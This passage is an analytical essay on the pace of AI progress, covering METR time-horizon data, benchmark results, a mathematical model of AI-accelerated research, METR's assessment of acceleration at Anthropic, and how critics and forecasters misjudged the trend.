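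METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in two software frameworks, and the results suggest that the choice of framework is not a large part of the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was 122 minutes in the older framework and 164 in the newer one, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. Each difference is about half a doubling, and the differences partly cancel out across models. The comparison does not show how much of the models' ability depends on having tools at all.

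The easiest gains from a new method often come early. Suppose a single fault causes half of an agent's failures. Fixing it halves the failure rate, which doubles the length of task the agent can complete. After years of such repairs, the remaining failures might come from 1,000 faults that each cause 0.1% of them. Developers would then have to fix 500 faults for the next doubling. In this example, the immature system improves faster because its worst faults are common and easy to find.

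The same example shows how progress can slow long before a system is perfect. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a similar slowdown once developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. But a larger model or a new training method can remove hundreds of faults at once, as written reasoning did in the adding task.

### Fast transitions since 2025

Several tests that models almost always failed in 2025 are now easy or nearly easy for them. When Humanity's Last Exam was published in early 2025, the best model in its paper scored 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models that had reached 74% by November 2026. The newer score includes the use of tools, so the two results are not directly comparable. The odds of a correct answer rose 33-fold, or five doublings, in under two years.

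Progress in mathematics was even faster. In October 2025 the best score on FrontierMath was about 25%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of that test.

AISI's network tests are closer to practical work because a model has to pursue one goal for many hours. After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has much stronger security and no planted weakness. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

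Two models solved Zero Energy before the end of the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. However, the older model failed the same test, so the easy conditions do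 not explain the difference between generations.

Fixed tests tend to make steady progress look sudden. At the recent growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% in 11 months on ARC-AGI, but takes two and a half years on WeirdML. Developers and journalists also report the most dramatic improvements and give less attention to tests on which models have barely improved. The reported improvements therefore prove that a model generation's failures can disappear within months, but not that most of them do.

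### Technologies that stayed immature for decades

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of the opposite kind. In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the pedals. Waymo, a sister company of Google, didn't open a taxi service without human drivers to the general public until 25 years later, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

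Self-driving cars have taken a long time to arrive partly because driving demands extreme reliability. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Suppose an early self-driving car would crash every 10 miles if nobody took over. It would have to become 50,000 times safer to match human drivers, which is 15.6 doublings. Even if its safety doubled every 18 months, this would take about 23 years. A technology can therefore improve exponentially for two decades while remaining too dangerous to use.

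The last errors were also the hardest to find. If a test fleet drives 10,000 miles a day, a fault that occurs every 10 miles will show up about 1,000 times a day, while one that occurs every 500,000 miles will show up once every 50 days. As a car improves, its engineers get fewer examples of the remaining faults, and those examples have less in common.

How much this applies to AI agents depends on the job. If nobody checks the work and mistakes are expensive, an agent needs reliability closer to what cars need. With a constant failure rate, the 99.99% horizon is about 7,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Raising the 99.99% horizon to the current 50% horizon would take 12.8 doublings, which is nearly four years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and more than seven years if it doubles every seven months. It will take longer if the remaining errors get harder to remove.

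Speech recognition was also immature for decades before it improved quickly. Users had to constantly correct the dictation programs sold in the 1990s. Error rates fell sharply after neural networks replaced older statistical methods. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported a 5.9% error rate on recorded telephone conversations, about the same as that of professional transcribers. In 2005, both speech recognition and self-driving cars were plainly immature, and no one could have predicted from that alone which would be ready first.

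An AI system's faults determine how much it has to improve to do a given job. They suggest slow progress only if they persist from one generation of models to the next. Models have become more reliable on METR's software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, compared with 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 half a year earlier, although METR changed some of the tasks in between. Marcus's doubts about generality are harder to settle because there are far fewer repeated measurements of work that software cannot check.

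## Whether AI that speeds up AI research makes growth compound

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building new ones. If better models speed up this research, even better models could arrive sooner and speed it up further. In November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Whether the pace will keep rising depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

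### A model of research feedback

Without feedback, developers sustain exponential growth by increasing their chips, staff and spending by a steady percentage each year. With feedback, the software they are improving also does some of the research. The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns covers both cases, once research effort in general takes the place of compute for experiments:

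g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.8, twice the effort gives 1.74 times the growth rate. The exponent β sets how much harder research becomes as the software improves. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises.

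While people do all the research, A grows exponentially only as long as R does. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much effort. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above one, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so growth is faster than exponential. If the ratio is one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, the growth rate falls. The table shows how long each doubling takes when λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

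| β | λ/β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months, which makes the curve hyperbolic. In the last row, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research, so full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. As long as AI only assists people, doubling A less than doubles R, so the ratio has to be well above one before growth accelerates.

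### Estimates of the ratio

The ratio varies widely between fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. The ratio is therefore about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

Estimates for software are closer to one. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, progress would slow even after full automation, and at the top it would accelerate sharply.

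Past data may also overstate the ratio. AI developers hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. Using AI to do researchers' work does not by itself add chips.

### Whether experiments need scarce compute

Suppose half the time on a research project goes into writing code and the other half into waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

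The bottleneck is less severe if researchers can change how they work. When code takes little effort to write, they can test ideas in smaller experiments or check more carefully for bugs before they start an expensive run. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means how fast researchers do all parts of their work. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under this formula, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research with the same compute.

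In the feedback model, if the number of chips is fixed, 0.55 replaces λ, and growth accelerates only if β is below 0.55. If the number of chips could grow in step with the software, the two exponents would sum to 1, and growth would accelerate as long as β was below 1.

Nobody has settled how far labour can replace compute. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Labour was a good substitute for compute in one version of their model, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute were complements, so extra labour achieved little without extra compute.

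### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

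METR's main measurement is that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. The Indian Express reports that the data include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which was lower because it left out the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

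The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The size of the speed-up therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani describe these in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that software or a language model can grade, and report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also lists reasons it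 might have underestimated the change, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

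The published benchmark results may not be METR's best evidence. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, relays a comment by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that the scores were just the part Anthropic did not redact. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Critics of the benchmark analysis may therefore be wrong about the conclusion even if they are right about the scores, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell.

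### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

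In November, Anthropic published two statements a day apart that appear to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it announced that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the card assesses one model, while the filing is based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

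The filing is a company's judgement about its own future, and Anthropic had reasons both to understate and to overstate its pace. Its policy calls for stronger security by the time it reaches the threshold, which is a reason to report slower progress, but fast progress appeals to investors. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks.

### What caused the acceleration

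METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR says the 80% estimate is substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

The timing supports a role for AI. Rodriguez notes that the faster trend began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. She adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. Much of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure is redacted, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

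The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano stress the growth in inputs instead. Anthropic has been spending far more each year on chips and people, which would produce rapid progress even if AI contributed nothing to research. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. However, inputs can explain an acceleration only if at least one of them began growing faster than before, and METR has ruled this out only for training compute. Faster growth in staff or in compute for experiments could still account for part of the change.

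Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference could mean either that the scores understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Catching up can look like acceleration. Suppose the leading company gains 14 points a year and a rival starts 7 points behind. If the rival catches up in a year, it gains 21 points, 1.5 times as many as the leader, even though the frontier has not sped up. This kind of acceleration ends once the rival reaches the frontier.

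Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast. But the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump, which is evidence that the jump isn't the whole explanation. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result by checking it against public data, but the check convinced him.

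The frontier as a whole shows no comparable change so far. The top score on Epoch AI's index was still rising by 14 points a year in early November, but that figure excludes Anthropic's best models, which were not yet public. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and was not just catching up, the public trend should steepen once it releases those models.

It would also take a lot to double the rate of progress without faster growth in compute. METR itself had thought a substantial acceleration unlikely, because progress depends on compute and research has diminishing returns. According to the estimates for OpenAI up to 2025, more compute and better algorithms contributed about equally to progress. If compute keeps contributing the same amount each year, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate.

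### Productivity inside Anthropic

Anthropic's employees believe that AI has sped them up far more than twofold. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the newest internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

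METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered with emoji reactions, and people judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%, with an interval of 2% to 39% (METR 2026). In a later trial, some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both intervals included zero. The true gain may have been much larger, because by then many programmers stayed out of the experiment, or kept certain tasks out of it, to avoid working without AI.

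Even if each researcher did become 12 times as productive, the pace of research would rise only 3.9-fold on Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain more strictly. Under its definition, a company must value its AI as much as it would value having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

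Anthropic's code provides a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out how large the real gain might be. If researchers spent a share s of their time on coding before AI, and their code output has grown by a factor M, then in the simplest model their total output has grown by

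U = M^s

With s at one half and M at 8, U is 2.8. The formula assumes that AI has not helped with anything except code.

This is more than the 1.8 in the bottleneck example, because researchers in Kwa's model can replace other work with code. The eightfold increase in code suggests that they do, because if every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, neither total output nor the amount of code could more than double.

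Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A correction near the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also be producing low-value code, such as tools they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

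The next table applies the simple formula, and then Greenblatt's, to Anthropic's code output in three successive quarters.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to before 2025 | Implied researcher output | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

AI assistance on this scale would explain only a small part of a doubling in late 2025, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered then. Its contribution then grew quickly, and by the second quarter software research would have been running 1.8 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress and compute contributes the other half at its old rate, models would improve 1.4 times as fast overall, which matches the lower estimates from the benchmark data. The assistants have improved since June, so the effect was probably larger by October.

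Expectations before METR's study were lower still. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, and said after reading the study that he had been seriously wrong.

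### How an immature assistant can start the loop

An AI agent can speed up research even if it fails most of the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result take a total of 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The expected time is 0.75 + 6 × (1 − p) hours, where p is the agent's chance of success, so delegating saves time on average when p exceeds 12.5%.

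OpenAI's agents were close to that point in March 2026, when they completed 13% of tasks of four to eight hours without help. At that rate, delegating the six-hour task saves about two minutes. By October the rate had risen to 35%, which cuts the expected time to 4 hours 39 minutes, so the researcher works 1.3 times as fast even though the agent still fails almost two times in three. If checking the agent's work took two and a half hours instead, delegating would slow the researcher down, as AI did in METR's first trial.

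People also choose different experiments when a failure wastes little time. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement. Another described promising directions that they found only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The researchers still had to recognise which results were promising.

Most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from assistance of this kind, although some work is becoming more autonomous. Rodriguez cites company figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, under human supervision. In an earlier review of Anthropic's safety reporting, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated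 it.

Agents working alone are much weaker. In METR's expenditure-horizon test, the best agent made training about 1.5% faster on a budget of up to $10,000, well short of what people would have achieved. Each gain uses up one of the easier ideas, which is the effect that β measures. Without that effect, 47 gains of 1.5% at the same price would double the training speed for less than half a million dollars, a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

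Recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, would require much more. Anthropic considers it possible but not inevitable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 30 November essay that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

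### Why a doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself

A single improvement in research tools can temporarily double the pace of progress. Suppose growing numbers of staff and chips make software twice as good every 12 months. Then AI assistants arrive that double this growth rate but never improve themselves. Because the software improves faster, the remaining ideas become harder to find sooner, and the growth rate gradually returns to its old value. The software stays 2^(1/β) times as good as it would have been without the assistants. At β = 0.8, that is about 2.4 times as good, or 15 months ahead.

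The assistants have to keep improving for the pace to stay doubled. The loop sustains itself only if they improve fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research without ever more chips and staff. Anthropic's data cannot show whether this is happening, because chips and staff were growing too. Kwa estimates compute growth at threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research input 1.6-fold a year even if AI contributes nothing.

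METR looked for signs that the loop was about to stall and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It also observed no strongly diminishing returns. This is the study's most important evidence about the ratio, since a ratio well below one would eventually produce diminishing returns. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, METR is not confident in the result, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Diminishing returns would also be hard to see after only a year of faster progress.

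Some researchers have nevertheless shortened their forecasts sharply. Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Such forecasts depend on the pace of progress continuing to rise well past double. If the pace doubled and then held steady, each year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. Growth on METR's time-horizon chart would still be exponential, with half the doubling time.

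The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that keeps speeding up from one generation of models to the next while chips and staff grow no faster than before. Anthropic has introduced a rule that directly slows the loop slightly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its three unreleased models finished training within about three months, so two weeks is a sizable part of the time each was the company's newest. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research the rule covers.

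## What short-run critiques of hype get right and wrong

Critics of AI hype often make three claims in the same article: that a company has oversold its product, that its new model is a disappointment, and that AI progress is ending. To show overselling, a critic only has to compare what the company promised with what customers got. To judge a new model, a critic has to compare it with older models and its competitors. The claim that progress is ending is about the growth rate, so it requires measurements of several generations of models, or a reason to think whatever drives the growth is running out.

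Suppose a company promises that its next model will handle tasks eight times as long as its current one can. Seven months later the model arrives and handles tasks twice as long. The company oversold the model and reviewers are right to be disappointed, but task length is still doubling every seven months.

AI companies did oversell some products in 2025. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the web browsers OpenAI and Perplexity launched with built-in agents struggled to attract users. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a shopping feature, gave underwhelming results in a trial with Walmart. Yet agents made enormous gains in programming and research over the same period.

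Company leaders have also been too optimistic about dates. In January 2026, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months. The 12 months are not quite over, but in OpenAI's November report, the company's agents completed only a quarter of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

### Why successive releases look alike

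In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo, accused critics of misreading exponential growth. He complained that people see AI make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never program well, or try two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped. He compared them to the politicians and journalists who treated Covid-19 as a remote possibility in early 2020, when cases were already growing exponentially.

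Arithmetic supports his point about successive models. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a model two months newer has a horizon only 22% longer (2^(2/7) ≈ 1.22). Suppose a user's tasks are as long as the older model's 50% horizon. On a success curve with β = 1, the older model would succeed on 50% of them and the newer one on 55%, or one extra success in 20 tasks. A tester would need about 1,600 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

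Many users would notice even less, because both models succeed at nearly everything these users ask. On tasks a twentieth as long as the horizon, the success rate would rise only from 95% to 96%. But over two years, the same growth rate would make the horizon 11 times as long and raise the success rate on the first user's tasks from 50% to 92%.

Users would also notice little difference between neighbouring releases if progress had stopped, so their impressions are weak evidence either way. Schrittwieser relied instead on METR's chart and on GDPval, an OpenAI test of work tasks from 44 occupations. He predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If that means a 50% horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached it in February. But if it means dependable work without supervision, he was too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents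 completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators took it as a sign that AI had plateaued. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects the headlines. *New Scientist* reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wondered whether current AI was about as good as it would get for a while. He quoted Marcus, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

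Many complaints about GPT-5 as a product were fair. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without warning. The router, a program that chooses which version of the model answers each question, failed immediately, and OpenAI gave paying users their old models back. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor quoted by Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. In one independent ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting but fell below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

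The comparison with earlier generations was less fair. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, most people compared it with much older technology. By 2025, they had already seen much of the progress since GPT-4 in other models. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford names o1 and o3 as models that had shocked people. The next table uses the time horizons that Obsolete reports.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth in 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
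|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes (33-fold) | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 5 minutes to 137 minutes (27-fold) | 6.1 months |

The step to GPT-5 was slightly smaller but took five months less, so the horizon doubled a little faster. *New Scientist* had based its comparison partly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 44% on it and GPT-4 scored 86%, so GPT-5 could not have gained another 42 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which had more room for improvement, the score rose from 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 65% for GPT-5. Epoch AI found large gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the benchmarks people cared about when each came out.

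Shorter comparisons look much like the 22% example. The best measured horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 110 for Grok 4 (20%), and then to 137 for GPT-5 (25%). The total increase of 49% took less than four months, which is slightly faster than doubling every seven months.

Newport also gave a reason to expect slower progress, which is better evidence than a disappointing release. He argued that companies had gained less from larger pretraining runs since GPT-4 and had turned to further training that improves models only at particular kinds of task. He was partly right, because the largest gains since then have been in programming and mathematics. But those gains were much larger than he expected, and pretraining continued to improve models. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and GPT-6 Astra improved greatly even at answering without written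 reasoning.

For a few months, OpenAI's releases still seemed to fit a plateau. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, only 18% above GPT-5's. But METR described the improvement as on trend, and the interval around its estimate ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours the same month, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February. These results contradicted both the headlines and the Wharton team's sigmoid, which put the turning point two months before GPT-5's release.

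The broader index, the ECI, shows no pause either. Growing 14 points a year from o1-mini's score in September 2024, it would have reached 149 by August 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI still found the same growth rate more than a year later.

By then, the plateau story had reached Washington. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *Obsolete* reports that people there were soon discussing what would follow from GPT-5's failure.

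### METR's trials with programmers

Critics had better evidence that companies were overselling AI as a way to save programmers' time. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down by 19%. The trial covered 246 tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers worked on their own projects, so they had unwritten knowledge that AI agents lack. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, which tries to reproduce most of a web browser in JavaScript.

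The trial measured the tools of one period, so it could not show how fast they were improving. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but considered the results unreliable, mainly because developers were avoiding work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another did none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

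Choices like these can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 80% of the time on two of them and none on the rest. AI saves 16% overall, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial finds no saving. METR thought such choices affected only a minority of tasks, which would limit the error. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

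People on both sides have overstated METR's results. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts claiming that the follow-up proved an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from only ten developers, and its interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) used the 2025 slowdown to suggest that AI may still be slowing programmers down, although the tools had changed greatly. The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster, because the first trial showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly. METR thinks developers were probably getting more benefit by early 2026, but it has only very weak evidence of how much.

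### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have made mistakes in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought it plausible that a model would reach an eight-hour 50% horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months behind at that year's rate of 135 days per doubling.

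Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He also counted the year's results as evidence against a plateau soon after GPT-4, because progress had been at least as fast as the long-run trend. Newport was reacting to the same release, but Greenblatt compared it with a specific expectation, so he could see that progress had fallen short of the fastest scenario without slowing down.

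His next forecast was probably too low. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the following two years. At that rate, it would grow from GPT-5's corrected three hours on METR's newer tasks to 6.3 hours in February 2026, about half of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap alone is not conclusive, because METR's interval for that model starts at five hours.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised her forecast even faster. In mid-January 2026, her median prediction for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Five weeks later, METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon now had to double only once in the remaining ten months to reach her median, a slower pace than the average since 2019. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess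 to more than 100 hours.

Nobody can test Cotra's new guess on METR's chart, but Benjamin Todd's November estimate of 30 to 40 hours is above her original median and within her original range, so she may have overcorrected. She also doubts that very long horizons will mean much, since people can usually divide a project of many months into shorter tasks, and teams of agents might do the same.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider group of forecasters. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize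 problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Todd found that company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months. His own forecasts were mostly too low, because in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He had often assumed a rate halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one.

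Some forecasts that Todd does not mention were too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. Todd also covers only 18 months in which progress was unusually fast, so his results show that scepticism made forecasts less accurate in that period, but cannot show that it usually does.

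### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which five researchers at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes enough predictions with specific dates to be checked in more detail. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
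| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

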